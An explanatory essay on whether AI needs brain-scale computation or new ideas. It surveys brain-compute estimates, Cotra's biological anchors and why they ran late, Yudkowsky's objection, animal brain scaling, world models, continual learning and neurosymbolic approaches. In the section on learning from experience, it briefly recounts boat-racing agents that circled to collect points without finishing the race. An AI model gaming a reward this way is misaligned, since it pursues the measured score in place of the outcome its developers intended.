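Few people in this debate dispute the first two claims. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mentions one possible complication, Hameroff and Penrose's proposal that thinking depends on quantum states inside the brain's cells, but he finds it implausible and leaves it out of his estimates. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, begins by granting that a powerful enough computer could in principle do what the brain does.

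Estimates of how much computation the brain does are relevant to the claim about a comparable machine because they put a number on "comparable capacity", but they don't show how to write the program. The claim that a larger machine would be more intelligent needs separate evidence, either from artificial networks of different sizes or from animals with different brains.

Even if all four claims are true, they show only that a machine the size of a brain could be enough, not that it must be that large. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists. Someone who counts 100,000 bricks in it knows that 100,000 bricks can make a bridge, but not how few would do. Concluding that the machine must be as large as a brain requires the further premise that nothing much smaller would work, and a single example can't establish that.

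### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on edges or movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take

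10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Instructions are not quite the same as FLOP, so Grace (2015) used the typical ratio between the two in real computers to convert Moravec's figure to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It also anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear and adapts to changes in light. The scaling factor is also uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that an earlier version of his estimate, scaled by the number of neurons instead of by size, came to 10¹³. Other reasonable choices, such as energy use or the number of synapses, give factors from a thousand to a million.

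Moravec's total also leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admits is probably too few to simulate one. His figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons do together, and nobody has written such programs for most of the brain.

He did have a practical reason to think that a lack of computing power was limiting robots. For years the computers available to robotics researchers had stayed at about a million instructions per second. During the 1990s their speed rose a hundredfold, and robots began to manage tasks such as driving long distances.

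### Counting synapses and signals

Bostrom's upper estimate comes from counting connections. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits of information per signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second but thought the true value might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so a program might not need to copy every neuron. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower estimate.

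The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar count in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022), Kurzweil assumed 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second and 1,000 calculations for each, which gives 10¹⁹ calculations per second for a detailed emulation. But he thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does without copying how its cells do it.

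The most careful of these estimates is Carlsmith's. He made it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives most weight to a method that counts only the signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a cell, he reasons, can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends out. The calculation has three inputs:

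- Synapses in the brain: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵
- Signals arriving at each synapse per second: 0.1 to 1
- FLOP needed to model the effect of each signal: 1 to 100

The lowest values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one signal per second and 10 FLOP per signal, the result is 10¹⁵. Much of the difference from Bostrom's calculation comes from the firing rate, which Bostrom puts at 100 times a second and Carlsmith at no more than once.

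A model must also calculate whether each neuron fires in response to its inputs. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP per second per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. The brain also signals in other ways, including through chemicals that spread more widely, but most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary signals between neurons.

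Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He warns that the science is far from settled. For example, one team needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and if every neuron needed such a network, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP per second. But much of the brain's activity may be noise or duplication, and evolution had to work within limits on energy and space that don't apply to engineers. He finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

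### Checks on the estimate

Carlsmith compared his range with several estimates that don't depend on counting synapses. One repeats Moravec's approach using modern neural networks that predict how cells in the retina fire. This approach suggests 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. The networks may use far more computation than the task requires, so he treats these estimates as only weak evidence that his range is too low.

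Another estimate uses the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith guessed that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and other plausible values change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

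Physics suggests an upper limit on the FLOP needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Ordinary computers erase at least one bit with each operation, but the brain might not, so this limit is not strict. Still, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

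| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by size | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom | Synapses, at 100 signals per second | up to 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil | Function of each brain region | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil | Detailed emulation | 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith | Signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith | Image recognition in the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

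The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of ten million, but most fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. They are less independent than they look, because Bostrom borrowed Moravec's figure, and Bostrom, Kurzweil and Carlsmith all multiplied a number of synapses by a firing rate.

Computers have already reached these speeds. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, more than Bostrom's upper estimate and about 40 times what Kurzweil thought sufficient. It was not intelligent, because nobody had a suitable program to run on it, and none of these writers claimed that speed alone was enough. The hardware also needs a large memory that the processor can reach quickly. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 trillion bytes.

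### Cotra's biological anchors

Training is one way to get the missing program, but it takes far more computation than running the finished network for a moment. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used the estimates of brain computation to forecast when developers could afford to train a system that would transform the economy. Her reference points, which she called biological anchors, are guesses at the total computation that training would take, each based on a feature of biology.

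The simplest anchor is the lifetime anchor, the amount of computation one brain does between birth and adulthood. The largest is the evolution anchor, the amount done by the nervous systems of all the animals that lived while the human brain was evolving. The anchors between them are based on using 2020 methods to train a network about as large as the brain.

The computation needed to train a brain-sized network depends on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. Suppose it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and needs 10¹³ rounds of training. Training takes 10²⁸ FLOP if each round lasts a second, 3.6 × 10³¹ if it lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10³⁵ if it lasts a year. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years because nobody knew how much of human ability depends on projects whose results take a long time to arrive.

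She weighted the anchors, combined them, and compared the result with a forecast of how fast effective compute would grow. This gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### Models have already passed the lifetime figure

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real systems. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so with Carlsmith's central figure, a brain's total by that age is

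10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that used to train xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how many human lifetimes of computation each figure represents under different assumptions about the brain's speed.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 10⁹ seconds | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
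|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 lifetimes | 500 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | one fifth of a lifetime | 5 lifetimes |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | almost nothing | almost nothing |

On the central estimate, both models used far more computation than a person does while growing up, yet neither could do everything an adult can. A lifetime's worth of computation is therefore not enough with the methods that produced them. Only a much higher estimate of the brain's speed would change this conclusion, since Grok 4 used more than the lifetime figure even at the top of Carlsmith's main range.

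A baby's brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped, while a network starts with random weights. The brain may also get more out of each calculation, or learn from better experience. Any of these would explain the gap, so the totals don't show what the models lacked.

The models also don't show that a lifetime's worth of computation is necessary. A system that reached human level with less would show that it isn't. The anchor has been more useful as a rough guide. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the central figure, and language models became useful for a wide range of skilled work as training compute grew from there to a few hundred times the central figure. That could be a coincidence, but it would have been more surprising to someone who had expected human-level abilities to need a billion times as much.

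### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor is meant as a fallback. If researchers found no better way to produce intelligence, they could in principle repeat evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, puts the total computation required at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but other accounts of Cotra's report give 10⁴¹. Nearly all of it comes from nematodes, tiny worms with simple nervous systems but an enormous population.

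Even the lower figure equals the computation of 10¹⁷ human lifetimes, or 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. If effective compute grew tenfold every year from Grok 4's level, developers would need about 14 years to reach the lower figure and about 18 to reach 10⁴⁵.

The figure is also incomplete as an upper limit, because it counts the calculations inside the animals' brains but not those needed to simulate their bodies and surroundings, which drove much of the selection. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, so a directed search could take far less computation, while a repeat of evolution might never produce anything like a human.

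### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks this way of forecasting is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

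Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect large differences. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in half a second must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, and some problems that take a great deal of computation to solve in parallel take little to solve in sequence. Transistors are also more precise than synapses, which are noisy. He is confident that someone who understood intelligence well could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations than the brain.

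According to Yudkowsky, a forecast depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing AGI would take given what they know. Only the first appears on a graph. Since knowledge mostly accumulates, the computing required falls over time, and an estimate based on today's methods is likely to be too high. He recalls a calculation from about 2006 that evolving the brain took around 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent later turned out to train networks with vastly less computing, and he expected later methods to reduce the requirement below Cotra's figures in the same way.

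Yudkowsky also distrusts such forecasts because of their record. He says Moravec predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain, but Moravec recalls predicting that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. Yudkowsky adds that forecasts tend to put AI thirty years in the future, as Cotra's did.

Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms, and her defenders replied that it was meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If training a brain-sized network with known methods would be enough, discovering a method that needs less compute can only bring the date forward. This is a good reply about the latest plausible date, but it doesn't justify treating the middle of the forecast as the most likely date.

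The energy analogy is also less damaging to Carlsmith than to Cotra. A computer that simulates a brain doesn't have to use 20 watts, but it must carry out the simulation's calculations. If a fairly simple model of each neuron captures everything that matters, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to run a mind, even on a computer very unlike a brain. Yudkowsky's claim that a good designer could use fewer operations supports the view that this amount is enough. He objects to treating it as the amount developers will need with whatever knowledge they have at the time.

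### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026 Cotra's date looked too late to most people in the field, and Astral Codex Ten examined why. Its figures come from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data from the research group Epoch. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the rate she expected gives a 600-fold increase, and the actual rate gives a 140,000-fold one. Her estimate of how much companies would spend on computing was close. Her main error was to underestimate progress in algorithms, whose efficiency she expected to grow 1.3-fold a year and which actually grew about threefold.

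Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a much faster rate for the same network. Cotra then lowered the rate further because she thought progress would be slower on broad abilities than on a single well-defined test. Later research suggested the opposite, that methods improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on older tasks where researchers have already found the easy improvements. Cotra had said that she had studied this part of the model least.

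When Crox put Epoch's figures into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. The biological anchors mattered much less. Astral Codex Ten notes that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The gap between the requirement and what was available in 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 22 years if the amount available grew 3.6 times a year, and 12 years if it grew 10.7 times a year.

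Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late, and partly right about the reason, since knowledge improved faster than the model assumed. But he had expected researchers to find a different approach, and so far the progress has come from larger and more efficient versions of the approach Cotra had in mind. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the model looked complex but depended on one or two numbers. He worried mostly about Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, but he also mentioned the limited evidence on algorithms.

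Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting a single number would have made the forecast very good. That is too generous, because 2030 only matches what many people now expect. Nobody has built AGI, so we can't tell which anchor was closest. The last six years do support Cotra's assumption that progress would be smooth enough to measure in effective compute.

### Does a machine need as many parameters as a brain has synapses?

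Some researchers compare the number of adjustable connections instead of speed. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, put the largest current models at about 10¹² parameters and the brain at roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. Because biological neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones, they suggest that human-level intelligence may require 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. They don't claim to know whether future AI will need networks this large. They propose a new kind of hardware that could run them, with the parameters built permanently into its physical structure, and the comparison with the brain is one of several reasons they give for developing it.

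If the lower figure of 10¹⁵ parameters were a real requirement, training the network at 20 tokens per parameter would take 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, about 2,000 times as much text as large models learn from. It would also take 1.2 × 10³² FLOP, 240,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the network had 10¹⁸ parameters of one byte each, reading it from memory once at a trillion bits per second would take 90 days.

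Existing models have perhaps a thousandth of the proposed minimum of 10¹⁵ parameters, yet they complete some tasks that take a skilled person hours and have written mathematical proofs that most mathematicians could not have found. They also hold far more factual knowledge than any individual. Those abilities therefore don't require 10¹⁵ parameters. Someone who defends that minimum has to say which other abilities depend on it and why, and "human-level intelligence" is too vague an answer.

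The argument gives little reason to expect that the synapse count matters for abilities that present models lack, although it still might, since nobody has trained a network with 10¹⁵ parameters. The argument assumes that one synapse is equivalent to at least one parameter, and that the brain uses most of its synapses for the abilities in question, although many help to control the body or process the senses. The allowance for complex neurons can also be 10 or 10 million, so the comparison with the brain does little to determine how large the machine must be.

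### Larger brains and more intelligent animals

If a machine could exceed the brain simply by being larger, then larger brains should go with greater intelligence. But an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, so weight is a poor guide. The elephant's brain also has about three times as many neurons, according to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who was on the team that estimated 86 billion for people. Almost all of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, however, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as the human cortex. People therefore rank ahead of elephants in cortical neurons, but not in total neurons or brain weight.

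Whales are a problem for this measure too. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) cites a count of about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the pilot whale, more than twice the 16 billion in the human cortex. Whales and dolphins are intelligent, and *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) describes abilities that resemble those of primates but evolved separately, in brains with a very different plan. But no whale has shown anything like human language or technology. This may be partly because whales live in water and have no hands, so it is hard to say how much their brains could do.

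Crows, by contrast, have brains that weigh only about ten grams and lack a neocortex. Yet they teach other crows, over several generations, to recognise a dangerous person, and they can plan how many calls to make. A small network with a different arrangement can evidently do things that many larger brains can't.

Size looks more important among animals with similar brains. The team that counted 86 billion neurons described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. On this view, people differ from other primates largely because they have more neurons of the same kind. That is the best biological evidence that a larger network of a given design can be more intelligent.

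But a brain's structure has to change as it gets larger. Grey matter holds most of the neurons and their local connections, and white matter holds the long fibres that link distant regions. Across 59 species of mammals, white matter volume scales as grey matter volume to the power 1.23, so a brain with ten times the grey matter has about 17 times the white matter. Primates partly avoid this disproportionate growth. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification across rodent and primate brains*, found that with the same number of cortical neurons, a primate has less white matter than a rodent and sends long connections from a smaller share of its neurons. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain* reports that, among 14 primate species whose brains vary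 350-fold in size, larger brains have sparser long-range connections and longer communication paths.

Werbos and Wack go much further, dividing mammal brains into four architectures (rodent, primate, human and cetacean, the group that includes whales and dolphins) and arguing that none arose from another by adding more of the same. Their main evidence for a distinct human architecture is a study of ion channels, the pores through which electric charge enters and leaves a neuron. In nine of the ten species studied, larger neurons had more densely packed channels, which kept the number of channels per volume of cortex constant. Humans were the exception, with far fewer channels than this pattern predicts. Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved may have gone into long-range connections.

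The exception is interesting but doesn't establish their explanation. They point to the large amount of white matter in the human brain, about 77% of the volume of grey matter by midlife. Yet by their own figures the ratio approaches 80% in whales and elephants, so a high ratio can't be what sets people apart. They also rank architectures but decline to rank the animals' intelligence, so their scheme can't show how much intelligence each reorganisation added. The evidence is especially weak for whales, because nobody has recorded activity in a whale's brain during complex behaviour.

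Average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while the human brain stayed biologically the same. Better schooling and other changes in people's surroundings evidently let brains of the same size do much better, at least on those tests.

Comparisons between species can't separate the effect of size from that of design, because evolution nearly always changed both together, along with the animal's body and way of life. Engineers can test the effect of size alone by training networks of several sizes with the same design and data. Larger networks perform better in these experiments, though with diminishing returns. These results support the idea that a larger machine could exceed the human level more directly than comparisons with whales, elephants or crows do.

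## The view that present systems lack a capacity the brain has

Larger networks perform better, but some researchers doubt that growth alone will ever give them certain abilities that people have. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that developers would not reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models (Fortune, 2025). Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says the field is now back in an "age of research", with much bigger computers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Sutskever's and Hassabis's remarks appear in the 2026 Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

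Many academics share these doubts. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the future of the field, included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If only some of them answered the AGI questions too, the 76% may not represent all 475. The answers also date from before spring 2025, so they don't reflect later systems.

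The AAAI report, written by 24 researchers, was more specific about the missing capacities. According to the news site The Decoder, it said that current systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously and have no structured memory of events. Other researchers have their own views of what is missing, and several have started companies to build it.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun thinks machines need a better world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of their own actions. Someone about to lift a full cup can imagine it tipping and adjust their grip first. Language models learn by predicting tokens, and many video generators learn by predicting pixels. LeCun objects that predicting every pixel wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

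LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that his group at Meta trained on video. Each training step hides parts of a clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the numbers for the hidden parts. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to produce the correct numbers. Real lists are much longer, but if the correct list were (2, −1) and the prediction were (1.5, −1.2), the error would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

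Recording unpredictable details such as the leaves only increases the error, so training tends to make the encoder leave them out. The error would also disappear if the encoder gave every clip the same numbers, but the predictions would then be useless. To prevent this, the weights of the copy that produces the target numbers are set to a running average of the encoder's past weights. The copy therefore changes slowly, and training never adjusts it directly.

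The team trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to estimate how the summary would change after a given arm movement. To plan, the system compares a picture of the goal with the predicted results of many possible movements. It carries out the first movement of the best sequence, looks again and plans again.

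Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The arms picked up an unfamiliar object and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts with a cup and 65% with a box. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that planned by generating video. These results support LeCun's claim that abstract prediction is efficient. But the tasks were short, and the researchers gave the robot pictures of the intermediate steps, so it didn't have to work out those steps itself.

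V-JEPA 2 also improved with scale. Training on eleven times as many videos raised its average score on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, using a network three times larger added 1.5 points, and training for longer added 0.8. LeCun's method changes what a network predicts but still benefits from more data and parameters. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Improving them as much as GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 would take far more video, which is harder to collect than text.

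LeCun has since left Meta and started AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars. The company hopes to extend world models beyond physical objects, so that a machine could plan something like entering a new market by predicting the effects of each step. V-JEPA 2 did nothing of this kind, and it is unclear whether a model that has learned how objects move would help predict how customers behave.

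Some researchers go further and say that a system has to act to learn causes. A system that only watches may notice that people open umbrellas when it rains, but it can't find out whether opening one brings rain. Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, argue that superintelligence requires the ability to predict the effects of one's own actions, a long-term memory for the lessons of experience, and active learning, in which the system chooses actions partly for what they will teach it. They propose tests but report no experiments. AAAI's chapter on AI with a physical body, however, says that interacting with the world is enough to learn causes but not strictly necessary.

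### World models inside language models

A network might also develop a world model without anyone designing one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw the board or the rules, but it learned to suggest legal moves almost every time. The team trained a separate network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the probe was right about 98% of the time. When the team changed that activity as if a disc had switched colour, the model suggested moves that suited the altered board. So the model had learned to represent the board and used this representation to choose moves.

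*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides contrary evidence. The researchers trained similar networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but when the team reconstructed the map that those directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist and roads that would have to pass over other roads. Closing 1% of the streets reduced one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 67%, whereas a driver with a good mental map would have taken another route.

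The same team tested two Othello models and found a coherent picture of the game in the one trained on random games but not in the one trained on championship games. Random games reach many strange positions, so a model trained on them can't rely on a few familiar patterns. Championship games, like efficient taxi routes, cover only a small part of what is possible.

The Othello result refutes the claim that a system trained only to predict tokens can't have a world model, and the New York result shows that good predictions don't guarantee one. The New York result also weakens Branwen's argument that a lower prediction error reflects deeper understanding, because the taxi networks made almost no errors on ordinary routes. These were all small networks, each trained on one narrow task, so the results don't show how good the largest language models' world models are. But they suggest that broader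 and more unusual training data might improve those world models without a new architecture.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning until 2026, thinks the main limitation of present systems is that they learn from people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton argue that imitating human data can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to take it beyond what people know. They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a patient's heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of a plan, so an agent could discover that a plan works even if it looks odd to people.

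Present systems learn only partly by trial and error, because their reinforcement learning builds on what they learned from human text. Silver wants trial and error to produce that initial knowledge too. According to Transformer, he raised over a billion dollars in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company with no product yet.

His best evidence is his own earlier work, which showed that superhuman play in Go does not require human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and won 100 games out of 100 against an earlier version that had started by imitating people and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero repeated the achievement in chess and the Japanese game shogi.

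A program can play millions of games in a few days, and every game has a clear result. A company that trained a program to run a hospital in the same way would have to wait months to see the results of a decision, and would often be unsure which decision had caused them. It would also have to choose a reward that measures what it wants. When OpenAI trained agents to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, the agents circled endlessly to collect points without finishing the race.

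Self-driving cars show how much experience the method can require, even with a fairly clear goal. Transformer reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while a person learns to drive in tens of hours. Starting with human text saves a great deal of trial and error. Silver and Sutton's argument is most convincing about the later stages of training, when a system knows most of what people know and can no longer improve by imitating them.

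### Continual learning

A person usually gets much better at a new job over six months, but a language model doesn't, because developers freeze its weights when training ends. It can use the text in its context, which is the text available to it while it answers, but this doesn't change its weights. The context is also limited. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

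The obvious solution, to keep training the network while people use it, tends to damage its old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The single neuron from the start of the report shows why. It was learning to output 2 for the inputs 1 and 2, and if its training continues, the weights settle at 0.7 and 0.65. Suppose it then has to learn a second task, to output 0.2 for the inputs 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, training changes only the first weight, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2. The neuron gets the new task right, but its output for the old one drops from 2 to 1.5.

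The neuron could have done both tasks. Weights of 0.2 and 0.9 give the right answer to each, and training on a mixture of the two would have found them. It lost the first task because its later training covered only the second. Developers avoid this in pretraining by mixing all the data, but they can't repeat pretraining every time a user teaches the model something.

One early remedy protects the weights that old tasks depend on. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained networks to reduce

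error on the new task + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

Here wᵢ is a weight's current value, wᵢ\* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Changes to important weights are penalised more, so the network learns mostly with the others. The method reduced forgetting on a series of Atari games, but each task leaves the network with fewer weights it can change freely.

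More recent methods confine each change to a small part of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large store of memory slots, and any piece of text activates only a few of them. For each new fact, they updated just the slots that it activated far more than ordinary text did. The model's score on general questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training changed all the weights and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts equally well in all three cases.

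A model can also help to write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to turn a passage into notes for its own further training. After training on the passage alone, the model correctly answered 33.5% of questions about the passage without seeing it again. Training on the notes raised this to 47.0%. But as the model learned more passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

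These experiments added facts to fairly small models. Learning a profession over several years is much harder, and Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning as a large open problem. Developers have ways around it. A model can keep notes in files and look them up later, which works well for facts but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Developers can also retrain a model every few months on the experience of millions of its copies, so that every copy benefits.

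A person can be intelligent without forming new memories of events. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American patient with severe epilepsy, and afterwards he could not remember anything new for more than a few minutes. He could still hold a conversation, and his IQ was above average. Like a trained model, he could use what he had learned before the operation. But he needed help with daily life, and he could not have carried out a research project lasting several years. Continual learning is probably unnecessary for answering hard questions but much more important for working alone over long periods.

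### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, believes researchers have not yet discovered the learning algorithm that makes people intelligent. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world during a person's life. The smaller one, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives such as hunger and curiosity and supplies the rewards. On this account, evolution had to specify a fairly compact learning algorithm and a set of rewards, and nearly everything a person knows comes from learning.

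Byrnes contrasts this with pretraining, which converts human-written text directly into behaviour. Early humans had no such text, but over thousands of generations people with brains much like ours invented language, farming and mathematics without a teacher. He doubts that a language model could do anything comparable, and he expects a system that used the brain's algorithm to need far less computation than today's models.

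Some experiments support the idea of a general algorithm in the cortex. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally handles hearing, the animals could still use those signals to see. Researchers have also written down one of the brain's learning rules before. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its prediction of future reward. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine cells behave much as this method would predict.

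But no working system supports Byrnes's proposal. The ferret experiments show that a region can take on another kind of input, but not that the whole cortex runs one simple procedure. People may also be less general learners than he assumes. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to Transformer that we might be better only at learning what matters in a human world, such as recognising faces and judging other people. How much less data people need is a separate question. If Byrnes is right, one discovery could upset forecasts based on effective compute, as Yudkowsky warned, but his view is hard to test before somebody makes that discovery.

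### The neurosymbolic case

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In the 1970s most AI researchers worked with rules alone. For example, to build a program that diagnosed bacterial infections, they asked doctors how they made a diagnosis and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Neural networks learn such things from examples, but they can break a simple rule that any conventional program would follow.

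The Decoder reports that about 60% of those who answered the relevant question in the AAAI survey thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons like a person. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, argues that people reason with a network of concepts that they can keep rearranging, while a language model's weights stay fixed. His company, Unreasonable Labs, adds a symbolic procedure to a language model. The company says its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet based on the scales of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and her editor then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar design. Scientists had already been publishing such designs for decades.

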